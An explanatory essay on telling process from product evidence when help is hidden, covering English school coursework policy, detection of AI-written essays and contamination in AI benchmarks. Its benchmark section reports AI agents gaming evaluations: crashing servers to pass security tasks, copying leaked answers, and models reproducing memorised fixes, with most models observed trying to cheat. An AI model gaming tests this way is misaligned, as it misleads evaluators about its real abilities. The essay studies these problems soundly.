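# Judging work by its process or its product when assistance cannot be observed

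## What finished work shows about whoever produced it

People often have to judge ability from work that they did not watch being done. A teacher marks an essay that a pupil wrote at home, an employer reads a cover letter, and an AI company counts how many programming problems its new model has solved. Product evidence is what the judge can learn from the finished work alone. Process evidence comes from watching the work being done, keeping a record of it or asking about it afterwards. Product evidence is usually easier to get, and it serves well enough when the judge knows what help the producer had. The judge lacks that knowledge when there is hidden assistance, which is any help that affected the work and that the judge cannot see, whether it came from a person, a source, a tool or earlier exposure to the answers.

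England has long experience of this problem. Its school exams gave marks for coursework, which pupils do during a course and often unsupervised, and its regulators eventually stopped trusting the unsupervised kind. AI developers now face the same problem, both because their systems give pupils help that teachers cannot see and because those systems may already have been exposed to the answers to the tests they are given.

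### Good work and able producers

The quality of a piece of work is a separate question from what it shows about its producer. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), the psychologist Samuel Messick noted that people use student portfolios to draw conclusions about both the quality of the products inside and the student's knowledge and skills, and that each kind of conclusion needs support.

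Hidden assistance harms finished work only as evidence of what its producer can do. An essay is no worse argued because a parent wrote it. Someone who just needs working software can often ignore who or what produced it and with what help, but an exam board cannot ignore this when it judges a student's work. The *Senior leadership team briefing pack* (2026) for schools in England bases the official case against AI-written coursework on the claim that qualifications "signal what a student can actually do".

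The two can even move in opposite directions. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied an online labour platform that gave some of its workers an AI tool for writing cover letters. Workers with access wrote letters that matched the job posts more closely. But after the tool arrived, the correlation between a letter's tailoring and the applicant's chance of a callback fell by 52%, and employers turned to work histories instead. The drop was immediate and was larger among experienced employers. Cui and colleagues measured employers' responses, not applicants' ability, so the 52% is a fall in how much employers relied on the letters. Still, employers would be expected to rely on them less if anyone could now easily produce a well-tailored letter.

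Help is much less of a problem when the judge knows about it. The Joint Council for Qualifications (JCQ), which represents the exam boards, bases its rules on this. Its *Information for candidates Non-examination assessments* (2026) requires candidates to tell their teacher about help from anyone else, and the teacher then records it. JCQ's *Instructions for conducting non-examination assessments (GCE & GCSE specifications)* (2026) covers help from teachers themselves. Teachers need not record general advice, but they must record detailed advice on how to improve a draft, and the marker must take it into account. Teachers may not give help at all if they have no means of recording it.

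### A worked example

Suppose 60% of candidates are competent. A competent candidate passes an unsupervised task 90% of the time, with or without help. An incompetent candidate passes 20% of the time without help and 90% with it. The judge sees only who passed.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 candidates, 600 are competent, and 540 of those pass. If none of the 400 incompetent candidates has help, 80 of them also pass, so a pass raises the probability of competence from 0.60 to 540/620, or 0.87. If half the incompetent candidates have help, 40 pass unaided and 180 pass with help, and the probability after a pass is 540/760, or 0.71. If all of them have help, 360 pass, and a pass leaves the probability unchanged at 540/900, or 0.60. If a share *h* of incompetent candidates has help, the probability of competence after a pass is 0.54 / (0.62 + 0.28*h*).

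The briefing pack for schools calls a grade for AI-generated work "meaningless", but passes as a whole become meaningless only when everyone who needs help has it. Otherwise, a pass keeps some value, though less than before for everyone who holds one. The value of a competent candidate's certificate falls from 0.87 to 0.71, even if the candidate worked alone.

A supervised test that 80% of competent and 20% of incompetent candidates pass gives 480 competent passes and 80 incompetent ones, so a candidate who passes has a 0.86 probability of being competent. This is slightly lower than for the unsupervised task when nobody has help. A competent candidate is 0.8/0.2, or 4, times as likely as an incompetent one to pass the supervised test, and 0.9 / (0.2 + 0.7*h*) times as likely to pass the unsupervised task. The two ratios are equal when 0.2 + 0.7*h* = 0.225, which gives *h* = 0.036. A supervised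 pass is therefore the better evidence once about 3.6% of the 400 incompetent candidates, or 15 people, have help.

| | Probability of competence after a pass | After a fail |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised, no incompetent candidate has help | 0.87 | 0.16 |
| Unsupervised, half have help | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| Unsupervised, all have help | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Supervised | 0.86 | 0.27 |

The 3.6% threshold is only a rough figure, because it depends heavily on the pass rates. It does not depend on the 60%, since the share of competent candidates affects both tests alike. If only 70% of competent candidates passed the supervised test, the threshold would be about 8%. If 90% did, it would be zero, and a supervised pass would be better evidence as soon as any candidate had help. If incompetent candidates working alone passed the unsupervised task 5% of the time instead of 20%, the threshold would rise to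 about 21%. The strength of the help matters too. If it raised an incompetent candidate's chance of passing only to 50%, an unsupervised pass would still mean a 0.73 probability of competence even when every incompetent candidate had help. Whatever the exact numbers, an unsupervised pass loses value as more candidates get help, while a supervised pass keeps its value as long as the supervision works.

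Fails are different because, with these numbers, a fail on the unsupervised task remains the stronger evidence of incompetence until about 57% of incompetent candidates have help. Judges can therefore keep using unsupervised work to find people who need more teaching long after they should have stopped using it to award certificates.

Collecting more work of the same kind does not help much either. Suppose the same half of the incompetent candidates have help every time and results are otherwise independent. Two unsupervised passes then raise the probability that a candidate is competent to 0.74. Further unsupervised passes cannot raise it above 0.75, because the helped candidates pass as often as the competent ones. One unsupervised pass and one supervised pass raise it to 0.91.

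All of this assumes that *h* is known, but in practice nobody knows it. Schools and exam boards can count only the cases they catch, so their figures leave out help that stayed hidden. According to the *Senior leadership team briefing pack*, penalties for breaking assessment rules in 2025 included 1,125 cases in which a student lost a whole GCSE (an exam taken at about 16) or A level (at about 18), and nearly 2,000 in which a student lost marks.

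### Messick's two threats

The example uses "competent" as if it meant the same thing in both tests, but often it does not. An assessment's construct is the ability it is supposed to measure, and Messick named two ways a score can misrepresent it. In construct-irrelevant variance, scores rise or fall for reasons unrelated to the construct. In construct underrepresentation, the test leaves out important parts of the construct. Messick held that both problems occur in every assessment.

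Irrelevant variance can push a score down or up. A history paper written in needlessly difficult English lowers the scores of pupils who know the history but read slowly. Messick calls the opposite case construct-irrelevant easiness, and one example is a musician who happens to have practised the piece set in a sight-reading test. The musician may have done nothing wrong, but the score is still too high as a measure of sight-reading. Hidden assistance and accidental familiarity with the questions both fall into this category.

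What counts as irrelevant depends on the construct being measured, and Messick admitted that this is "tricky and contentious". Skill in explaining mathematics is irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but relevant to a test of broader mathematical ability. Exam boards often draw such lines. Under JCQ's instructions, candidates who type their coursework may use a spelling and grammar checker but may not use an AI translation tool to generate it. Both tools improve the English, but the boards have in effect decided that the translation tool replaces something they want to measure.

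The usual way to prevent hidden assistance is to secure the task by putting candidates in a room, fixing the time and taking away their phones. This reduces irrelevant easiness but often causes underrepresentation. In England, graded work outside a written exam is now called non-examination assessment (NEA), and regulators allow it only where it is the sole valid way to assess essential knowledge and skills. In A level geography, for example, each candidate must independently investigate a question they have defined, and the school may not offer a list of titles. A two-hour exam would prevent help from parents and chatbots, but it would also leave out most of the investigation.

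In the worked example, the 0.86 after a supervised pass may then be the probability of something narrower than the ability in question. A lower probability for the whole ability can be more useful than a higher one for only part of it, but no formula determines when. Advocates of more realistic assessment have tended to suggest that it avoids this difficulty, and they often call such assessment "authentic" and "direct". Messick (1992), in *The Interplay of Evidence and Consequences in the Validation of Performance Assessments*, treated authenticity as a claim that the assessment leaves out nothing important, and directness as a claim that nothing irrelevant affects it. He called both claims promissory, meaning that the assessor still has to show they are true. Coursework has a fair claim to authenticity, but its directness is in doubt whenever the judge cannot tell whose work it is.

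Long, realistic tasks also take so much time that a candidate can attempt only a few. They show a lot about how the candidate handles each problem, but less about how the candidate would do on others. Messick described this as a conflict between depth and breadth that designers have to negotiate. A school that carefully checks one long project may be certain that the pupil did it but still be unsure what else the pupil can do.

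### Watching, recording and asking

Process evidence offers a way to keep the long task and still learn who did it. Someone can watch the work, the producer or a machine can record it as it happens, or someone can reconstruct it afterwards by questioning the producer. JCQ's *AI Use in Assessments* (2025) suggests all three to teachers. They can have pupils do a sufficient part of the work in class under direct supervision, examine intermediate stages to see whether the final version is a natural continuation of the earlier ones, and hold a short conversation to find out whether the pupil understands the work. Pupils who use AI as a source must also keep their questions and the generated text in a form that they cannot edit, such as a screenshot, and hand these in.

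Observation, records and questioning can each miss different things. A teacher who watches one hour of a ten-hour project has seen only that hour. A record can cover all ten, but the pupil may have written it the night before or left out the awkward parts. Questioning tests what the pupil understands at the time, and a pupil can come to understand an essay that someone else wrote. An able pupil may also answer badly because they are nervous or have forgotten the work.

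Judges put this evidence to two uses. One is authentication, which means confirming that submitted work is the candidate's own. The mark then depends on the product, and the process evidence only decides whether the product counts. The other is to give marks for the process itself. The exam board AQA does this in its project qualifications, in which students complete an extended piece of work of their own. AQA's *The project process and Production Log* (2021) describes a log in which students record the project from start to finish, along with a presentation and a final review. A student who makes an excellent object but does not document and explain the decisions behind it can miss the high marks, as AQA warns in its guidance for teachers. (AI developers have a rough counterpart in process supervision, which means training a model by rewarding each step of its work.)

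Using a log to authenticate a pupil's work is easily confused with marking the log itself. A log used for authentication can be untidy as long as it is true. Once the log earns marks, it becomes finished work in its own right, and the pupil can get hidden help with it too.

### AI systems as test-takers

AI developers measure their models mainly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for scoring and comparing models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent a "phenomenon", which exam researchers call the construct. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. The score matters only for what it shows about the phenomenon. A 2026 thesis, *Quantifying construct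 validity in large language model evaluations*, likewise treats a reliable estimate of a model's capabilities as the goal and benchmarks as a means to it.

Both of Messick's threats appear in benchmarks. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, which suggests underrepresentation. They also found that 38.2% reused material from earlier benchmarks or human exams, which makes it more likely that the questions were in a model's training data. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure.

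Averaging over many benchmarks works for errors that differ from one benchmark to the next, but not for a model that has seen the answers to most of them, for the same reason that ten unsupervised passes were hardly better than two. The thesis raises the possibility that the flaws would cancel out, appealing to the law of large numbers, before it argues for formal models of measurement.

AI evaluators have an advantage over teachers because they can record nearly everything an agent does during a test. (An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser.) The record is called a trace or transcript. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines it as the complete record of an attempt, including tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results, and distinguishes it from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. If an agent reports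 that it has booked a flight, the transcript contains that report, and the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Evaluators can grade either one, so they also face the choice between process and product.

How much the trace can reveal about hidden assistance depends on when the AI system received the help, which can be during the task or earlier, in training. A model's exposure to test questions or answers by either route is called contamination.

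Help during the task mostly comes from the internet. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran research agents on six sets of medical questions and searched their traces for three levels of leak: web addresses connected with the benchmark, pages with the question or its source, and pages with both the question and the answer. For MedMCQA, an older set of medical exam questions, the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions leaked from the web. In one case, the agent found the answer on a homework-help site and dropped its own line of reasoning to adopt it. Once an answer had leaked, accuracy was generally above 95%.

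Wang and colleagues estimate that the leaks inflated scores by up to 4%. This estimate is uncertain because it compares questions where the search returned benchmark-related addresses with questions where it did not, and assumes that the two groups are equally hard. The main agent did better on questions with such addresses in four of the six sets, but worse in MedQA and MedMCQA (86% against 90% in MedMCQA). This is probably because agents search longer on hard questions and so find more of these pages. If so, the comparison understates the effect of the leaks.

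AI agents can also cheat without assistance. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, written for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, distinguish solution contamination, where a model obtains information that gives away the solution, from grader gaming, where it exploits a fault in the scoring. In their records, at least 4.8% of attempts on one security benchmark succeeded through gaming, by crashing the target server instead of exploiting a particular weakness in it. Known cases of solution contamination were rarer, at least 0.3% on one benchmark and 0.1% on another. In the crashed-server cases, the grader passed bad work, so they concern whether the work is good. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that every model the institute checked for cheating tried to cheat at least some of the time.

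Help from training is harder to define, since everything a model can do comes from training in some sense. It counts as assistance when the model has already seen the test's questions or answers, like the musician who had practised the piece. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives a detailed case. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from public software projects, and hidden tests check each solution. OpenAI audited 138 problems that one of its models had often failed and found material faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests, for example, required a function name that the problem never mentioned. This is construct-irrelevant difficulty for a solver who hasn't seen the original solution. A model that has seen it can get past the difficulty, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible.

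A trace begins after training has ended, so it can show this kind of help only indirectly. It did in one of the 31 cases, where GPT-5.2's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer, mentioned a parameter that the hidden tests needed but the problem did not explicitly ask for, along with the software version that introduced it. For broader evidence, OpenAI had to use another model to question the models it was testing, for up to 15 turns per problem. For at least some tasks, every model tested could reproduce the original fix, or details of the problem statement word for word. Gemini 3 Flash did so when the problem was identified only by its catalogue number.

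## Why England's exam regulators stopped trusting unsupervised coursework

England's regulators have lost confidence in unsupervised coursework twice. In 2006 they decided to end most of it in GCSEs, after complaints about help from parents, teachers and the internet. In November 2026 they announced that they would propose changes to the remaining coursework in A-level history and English because of AI. Both times, they knew students could get hidden help but had little idea how common it was.

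### What coursework was meant to measure

The GCSE, which pupils first sat in 1988, replaced two older exams. One was the O level, taken by roughly the top fifth of pupils by ability, and the other was the Certificate of Secondary Education, which had extended exams to most of the rest. Almost every GCSE included some coursework. According to QCA's *A review of GCSE coursework* (2006), the government wanted to measure and encourage skills that timed written papers test badly, such as practical work, speaking and long pieces of writing. (QCA, the Qualifications and Curriculum Authority, regulated exams until 2010.)

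Torrance (2018), in *The Return to Final Paper Examining in English National Curriculum Assessment*, also argues on grounds of reliability that several pieces of work, done over a long period and in varied conditions, give a larger sample of what a pupil can do than one afternoon in an exam hall. Torrance quotes a 1978 official report, which pointed out that a teacher could observe how a pupil approached a practical problem in science or responded to criticism of a piece of writing. Such coursework would have given the teacher evidence of the process as well as a product to mark.

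QCA described a shift in coursework from a selection of the work pupils did on the course anyway to structured assignments that the exam boards developed. By 2004 a government working group was complaining that coursework had become an exercise rather than a learning experience. Pupils did much of it at home, where teachers could not watch them.

Politicians began to doubt coursework before the internet was a concern. According to QCA, roughly two in three 16-year-olds were taking English courses with no exam by the early 1990s. In July 1991 the prime minister, John Major, said there was far too much coursework and suggested limiting it to 20% of the marks in most subjects. The limits that followed were mostly higher, including 40% in English and 60% in art and design.

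The change in English was a rough test of how coursework had affected results. When coursework fell from 100% to 40% of the marks in 1994, the proportion of pupils with grades A* to C rose slightly, from 57.0% to 58.4%. The gap between girls and boys widened, although many people believed that coursework favoured girls. The steady overall result is weak evidence that the old coursework was honest, because exam boards set the grade boundaries and can keep the national figures level even if different pupils get the good grades.

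### The 2005 review

QCA's *A review of GCE and GCSE coursework arrangements* (2005) drew on about 1,700 questionnaire replies from teachers in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, along with interviews with 47 teachers and 460 candidates. The polling company MORI also telephoned 400 parents of 14- to 16-year-olds. At the time, coursework was a compulsory or optional part of 90% of GCSEs and 65% of A levels.

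Over 95% of the English teachers, moderators and candidates confirmed the value of coursework, and almost all the history teachers thought it an important part of the course. Science teachers were much less enthusiastic and spoke of "jumping through hoops" to collect marks. Most mathematics teachers opposed it. The following percentages are calculated from the counts for each subject in the appendices.

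| Subject | Called coursework valid and reliable | Named authentication as a problem | Said over half was unsupervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art and design | 94% | 4% | 7% |
| English | 89% | 11% | 33% |
| History | 85% | 16% | 38% |
| Science | 53% | 37% | 16% |
| Mathematics | 33% | 56% | 25% |

(The first and third columns leave out teachers who did not answer the question.)

English and history teachers reported more unsupervised work than mathematics teachers did, so a lack of supervision does not explain the result for mathematics. Mathematics teachers complained that formulae and answers were easy to find on the internet, and that a parent or older sibling could easily do the whole task. Schools could also choose tasks from a bank supplied by the exam board, so pupils all over the country might be able to use the same posted solution. An essay that suited a particular class and its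 teacher would have been harder to find.

The low figures for English and history are easy to misread because most teachers of these subjects reported no validity problem at all. Of the 25 history teachers who did report one, 24 named authentication.

Newspapers made the review sound more alarming than it was, though not in every respect. QCA's summary states that 66% of mathematics teachers found coursework "sometimes problematic". According to the appendix, however, the teachers were asked whether coursework was a valid and reliable method of assessment, and 108 answered no and 54 yes. Hilborne kept closer to that question in *Cheating prompts coursework probe*, a report for the teachers' newspaper Tes, writing that two-thirds did not believe coursework was valid and reliable.

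Hilborne also wrote that the review had revealed "widespread cheating by students and parents", which goes well beyond the evidence. QCA had referred to suggestions of deliberate malpractice in a very small proportion of cases. Some candidates admitted passing off a friend's or sibling's coursework as their own, but QCA did not count them. Among parents, 63% had helped with GCSE coursework, mostly by giving occasional advice, finding sources or checking spelling, and QCA considered most such help proper. Only 5%, or about 20 people, said they had drafted some of it. Among the 84 who also had children taking A levels, the figure was 1%, or one parent.

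The 5% may be too low, since parents had to admit it to an interviewer. But it covers any piece of coursework in any subject, so the share of all coursework that parents wrote must have been much smaller. The 5% can't be compared directly with the 3.6% threshold in the earlier worked example, which concerned help with a single task.

The review has better evidence about help from teachers. The rules required teachers to record any help they gave a pupil beyond what the whole group received, but only 15% did. Nearly all of these taught art and design, media studies or design and technology. Some of the others thought they did not have to record tutorials offered to everyone, even when only half the class came. Many teachers gave out templates and "writing frames" (outlines for pupils to fill in), which some exam board staff regarded as malpractice. Teachers told QCA that without tighter rules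 they gave "as much help as conscience permitted". In most subjects, markers had no record of this help and so could not allow for it.

QCA also checked teachers' marking and found little wrong with it. Most schools whose marks fell within the permitted tolerance were within one mark of the moderator, and there was no clear sign that coursework grades were gradually rising. But moderators judge the finished work, so they could agree with a teacher's mark even if a parent had written the essay.

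QCA concluded that the benefits of coursework "generally outweigh any drawbacks". It recommended clearer limits on help, stricter checks that the work was the student's own, and a decision on whether each subject needed coursework.

### The decision of October 2006

Less than a year later, QCA proposed to end coursework that teachers set and marked in nine subject areas, including English literature, history, geography and modern languages. It had already decided to remove coursework from mathematics courses starting in September 2007.

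Most heads of department still wanted to keep coursework. In May 2006 Ipsos MORI interviewed 700 heads of subject or department, 100 in each of seven subject areas, and 66% opposed removing it from their own subject. Tes' *GCSE coursework axed* (2006) reported this figure correctly but misreported another, saying that 82% "did not think their pupils used the internet to cheat". Those 82% had disagreed that their students used the internet too much for coursework. When asked whether internet use made coursework hard to authenticate, which is closer to a question about cheating, 63% disagreed and 31% agreed. Agreement was higher in English (41%) and religious studies (54%).

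Heads of department were more confident about their own pupils than about those at other schools. Three-quarters agreed that their students did coursework without external help, but 58% thought that candidates in some schools could gain an unfair advantage. Both views could be right if only a few schools had a problem, but many teachers may also have failed to notice outside help in their own schools.

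QCA also had evidence from its routine monitoring of exams between 2001 and 2005. In science, candidates could use model answers from the internet to get reasonably high marks without understanding the concepts or mastering the practical skills. In geography, much of the coursework seemed to be "highly managed by teachers", and it was hard to tell whether candidates had done it themselves. The monitors' overall view was that coursework, as it then stood, did not fulfil its purpose. Their verdict was harsher than the one in 2005, and they based it on the work and the marking rather than on a survey of teachers.

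In 2005 QCA had asked how well existing coursework was working and how to improve it. For the 2006 review, which concerned courses starting in 2009, the government had also asked it to deal with consistency between subjects, fairness and the burden on pupils. QCA started from what pupils were supposed to learn, and held that external assessment was normally the most valid way to test knowledge and understanding, and internal assessment the most valid way to test practical skills and performance. On this reasoning, it had to show only that an exam or a supervised task could measure much the same thing as history coursework with less doubt about whose work it was, not that cheating in history was common. Art and design, design and technology, home economics, music and physical education kept internal assessment.

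Cost prevented a complete return to exams. Exam boards checked only a sample of each school's coursework but had to mark every exam script. For a school with 200 candidates in English literature, QCA calculated that replacing coursework with another exam would mean 200 marking fees instead of the equivalent of at most 40. Nationally, the change would add half a million scripts a year and require more than 1,000 extra examiners. QCA therefore proposed developing supervised tasks that the exam board would either set or mark, and these became controlled assessment.

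### League tables or cheating

Tes put the decision down to "fear of cheating". QCA also gave the reason that league tables of schools' results, targets for exam grades and links between teachers' pay and their pupils' results had probably made internal assessment less valid. None of these existed when GCSEs began, but all three did by 2006.

QCA offered no measurements to support this, and it had little research on cheating in schools either. The two explanations overlap, because a teacher who redrafts a pupil's essay to protect the school's results is giving hidden help, as a parent would be. Supervising pupils should largely solve the problem if parents and websites are to blame, but it will not be enough if the teachers supervising them are under pressure to raise marks.

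Events under controlled assessment support QCA's explanation. *Whatever happened to school-based assessment in England's GCSEs and A levels?* (Opposs, 2016) describes how, before the GCSE English results of 2012, over a third of schools entered pupils early for the written exam and then worked out how many marks each pupil still needed from controlled assessment, which the schools marked themselves. Exam boards later found evidence that schools had marked too generously. In an online survey about GCSE controlled assessment, 220 of 548 teachers described at least one example of practices such as repeated correction and redrafting. Some said they gave feedback aloud or on sticky notes so that nobody could trace it. The teachers chose whether to take part, so this 40% is not an estimate for all teachers. Opposs was also a senior official at Ofqual, which replaced QCA as regulator, so he was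 defending his own organisation's later decision to cut this kind of assessment further. Even so, plagiarism does not easily explain the generous marking in 2012.

Whether a subject kept its coursework depended mainly on whether an exam could replace it. League tables probably did more than pupils' cheating to make teachers' marks unreliable, but they don't explain why only some subjects lost coursework. A good grade in art helped a school's results, just as one in history did, but QCA saw no way to test art properly in a written paper. The same pattern appeared when Ofqual replaced controlled assessment with non-exam assessment. Teacher-marked work fell from 25% of the marks to nothing in history, physics and business, but stayed at 60% in drama. Mathematics was the clearest case of the other problem, that anyone could find the answers.

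### AI and the second loss of confidence

The cuts of 2006 left most A-level coursework in place. Coursework essays still make up 20% of the marks in A-level history and English, and the regulator again has doubts about them.

Ofqual's chief regulator, Ian Bauckham, wrote in the *Letter to awarding organisation chief executives about malpractice* (March 2026) that the number of detected AI cases was "relatively low" but that teachers and others were worried about the real extent of misuse. He asked the exam boards to improve detection and deterrence, and to make authentication by both candidates and teachers more rigorous. FE Week's *Student AI confessions prompted rethink, says Bauckham* reported that students' confessions had made him more worried about the long-term future of non-exam assessment.

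At that stage he still discussed ways to save the essays. In April he told Schools Week that teachers might review the work at more "checkpoints" and sign it off as authentic, or that pupils might have to give fuller references (Booth, *Scrapping essays over AI fears 'never off the table', says Ofqual boss*). He also said that abolishing the essays might be right in some cases. By July he was promising "far, far more scrutiny" of any written coursework in reformed qualifications (Dyson, 2026, *More 'scrutiny' of coursework plans to protect exams from AI*).

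Ofqual's *Letter to awarding organisations about artificial intelligence in non-exam assessments* (2026), dated 18 November, went further. Bauckham wrote that it was increasingly hard to establish reliably whether unsupervised work, particularly extended writing, was entirely the student's own. Ofqual would "soon" propose changes to non-exam assessment in A-level history and all three English A levels, and would consider other subjects where authenticity was at risk. He did not specify the changes. He also wrote that not all non-exam assessment was inherently vulnerable to AI.

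The same day, he described the burden on teachers in a Schools Week article, *Pupils using AI to do coursework are cheating themselves* (2026). Teachers now have to look for an uncharacteristic style, an unexpected rise in quality or work much longer than expected, and then decide whether their suspicions justify a referral to the exam board.

Neither letter estimates how many students use AI dishonestly. This omission matters because a few dishonest essays might justify more checkpoints but not abolition. But Bauckham's main argument in November depended only on teachers being unable to tell whose work they are marking.

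AI has also changed which subjects are most exposed. In 2005 the teachers most worried about confirming that coursework was a pupil's own taught mathematics, where pupils could find ready-made answers. English and history teachers were among the strongest supporters of coursework. Letting pupils choose their own essay questions no longer gives much protection, because a chatbot can write a new essay on any of them. Ofqual's proposals will therefore concern two of the subjects whose teachers valued coursework most.

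GCSEs are under review at the same time. On 30 November, Ofqual (2026) opened a consultation on courses that schools would teach from September 2029. Under the subject proposals in Ofqual's *Part 2* (2026), exams would assess all of English literature, geography, mathematics, the sciences, computing and a new GCSE in natural history, and all of English language except spoken language. Art and design would be 100% NEA, though the exam boards would have to mark one of its components. Other subjects will follow in a second stage.

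These plans would change GCSEs less than they might seem to, because English literature, geography and physics already lost their teacher-marked components in the last reform. But they show how settled the preference for exams has become. Art is the exception for the same reason as in 2006, and also because teachers can more easily confirm that the work is the student's own. In 2005, more than half of the art teachers who answered QCA's question said that no more than 10% of the coursework was unsupervised. Bauckham told Schools Week that he was less worried about creative work done with paint and pens in front of teachers, although digital art still raised questions.

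### The case for keeping coursework

Teachers' organisations never agreed about coursework. Barbara Ball of the Association of Teachers of Mathematics told Tes in 2005 that, in the current climate, having no mathematics coursework would be better. Derek Bell of the Association for Science Education believed that most science teachers supported coursework in principle, but said many questioned the value of the four or five similar experiments it had been reduced to. After the 2006 decision, Terry Lamb, a past president of the Association for Language Learning, called it "a great loss" and blamed a suspicious attitude to education.

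The best argument for coursework is that pupils may learn less without it. Teachers of psychology, geography, and design and technology told QCA that pupils developed the skills of coursework in no other part of the course. If exams do not test planning, research and sustained writing, teachers under pressure to raise grades may stop teaching them. Employers and universities could then trust that a grade reflected the pupil's own work, but would learn less from it about what the pupil can do. To try to limit this loss, Ofqual plans to give 25% of the marks in geography to skills that include fieldwork, and 20% in the sciences to practical skills. But Ofqual itself calls the science assessment "indirect", because candidates will answer questions about practical work without doing any in the exam.

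Torrance argues that irrelevant help is a problem for exams too. Schools coach pupils for them, and with enough coaching a test measures preparation for the test rather than English or mathematics. QCA accepted part of this in 2006, when it described some GCSE exams as "somewhat tired, narrow and predictable". Coaching differs from ghostwriting because the coached pupil still has to produce the answers alone. But drilling pupils in predictable questions raises their scores more than their ability, and invigilators cannot prevent this.

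The argument from reliability is weaker. As in the earlier worked example, extra pieces of work add little if a pupil has the same help with each, and QCA doubted that pieces of coursework could count as independent evidence. But the proposed GCSEs would make the sample of work smaller. Ofqual expects its limits on exam time, if applied to all subjects, to cut an average pupil's exams by 2.5 to 3 hours in total, and most subjects would have no coursework to make up for the lost time. Ofqual says that validity and reliability will not suffer.

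In September 2025 Ireland began to phase in a reformed Leaving Certificate, the exam at the end of secondary school, in which every subject is due to have a project, practical or similar component worth at least 40% of the marks. The reform aims to assess a wider range of skills and rely less on the final exams. The State Examinations Commission marks these components, so an Irish school cannot raise its results by marking its own pupils generously, as English schools did in 2012. External marking does not show who did the work, so Irish teachers still have to authenticate it, and their unions have objected that AI makes this very hard.

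## Looking for signs of assistance in the finished work

Teachers who doubt that an essay is the student's own can check it against published sources, compare it with the student's earlier work or run it through software that looks for AI-written text. Each method uses product evidence to infer the essay's provenance (who or what produced it, and with what help). Similarly, people who test AI models search a model's output for signs that the model had already seen the test questions.

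### Copied passages and changes in style

Text-matching software, often called a plagiarism checker, compares an essay with a large database of web pages, publications and earlier essays. It marks the passages that match and shows their sources. The teacher can read both versions and decide whether the student copied, quoted properly or just used a common phrase. A long match is therefore good evidence, but an essay that a parent or a chatbot wrote may match nothing.

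A teacher can compare an essay with the student's earlier work without having to find a source. The signs listed in Bauckham's Schools Week article, such as an uncharacteristic style, could reveal help from a parent as well as from AI. But the teacher needs earlier work that the student certainly did alone, and a student who has used a chatbot all year may have a consistent style. Students are also supposed to improve during a course, so this method casts most suspicion on those who improve fastest.

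### AI answers in a university's exams

Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024), in *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, tested markers without their knowledge. In summer 2023 the researchers entered 63 scripts written by GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model, in five psychology exams at the University of Reading, under the names of 33 fictitious students. Another 1,134 scripts came from real students, who took the exams at home and were allowed to use books and the internet but not AI.

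The researchers gave GPT-4 each question with a word limit and an instruction to cite academic literature, then submitted the answers almost unchanged. The department had advised markers to look for work that seemed too good to be true, covered material from outside the course or cited sources that did not fit its claims.

Markers flagged 4 of the 63 scripts for any kind of misconduct or poor practice and missed the other 94%. Only two of the flags mentioned AI. With so few scripts, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 15%. All four flagged scripts were short-answer scripts. Markers flagged none of the 17 essays, although the essay system also ran a text-matching check. They did not know whose work they were marking, so they could not compare a script with the student's earlier work as a schoolteacher could.

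The AI scripts that escaped detection scored a little over five percentage points more than the real ones on average, or about half a degree class. Scarfe and colleagues also compared the AI scripts in each module with random groups of the same number of real scripts. The AI scripts had the higher median mark 83.4% of the time, but only 19% of the time in the final-year module. That module had just three AI scripts, and GPT-4, which wrote them, is now long out of date, so this is poor evidence that advanced work is safer.

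Scarfe and colleagues think markers would probably catch less than 6% of real cheating, because students would edit the AI's text. But markers may have improved since 2023, when AI-written scripts were new to them. The experiment cannot show how often markers suspect honest students, because nobody knew which of the real students had used AI.

### How many flagged students are innocent

A detector's false negative rate is the share of AI-written texts that it passes as human. For the markers at Reading, this was 94%. Its false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it flags as AI. The share of flagged students who are innocent depends on both rates and on how many students used AI.

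Suppose 10,000 students each submit one essay and 10% of them used AI. A detector with a false positive rate of 1% and a false negative rate of 20% flags 800 of the 1,000 AI essays and 90 of the 9,000 honest ones, so about 10% of the flagged students are innocent. If only 1% of students used AI, the same detector flags 80 AI essays and 99 honest ones, and 55% of the flagged students are innocent.

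If *p* is the share of students who used AI, *f* the false positive rate and *m* the false negative rate, the share of flagged students who are innocent is *f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *m*)*p*]. The table keeps *m* at 20%. Its top and bottom rows use false positive rates measured in recent tests of two commercial detectors.

| False positive rate | Innocent share if 1% used AI | If 10% did | If 30% did |
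|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 2% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 55% | 10% | 3% |
| 3.8% | 82% | 30% | 10% |

A teacher who checks only essays that already look suspicious starts with a higher *p*, so a flag is more likely to be correct. But the detector adds little if it and the teacher are both responding to the same thing, such as unusually polished prose.

Checking more essays per student also produces more false accusations. With a 1% false-positive rate and five essays each, up to 5% of honest students would be flagged at least once. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports such a rise when counting applicants instead of single essays.

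### How well AI-text detectors work now

Some detectors measure how predictable each word is to a language model, because AI text tends to be more predictable than human text. Others learn the difference from labelled examples. Either way, the user gets a label and a score. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) points out that AI detectors, unlike plagiarism checkers, cannot cite evidence for their results, so a teacher has no matching passage to look at.

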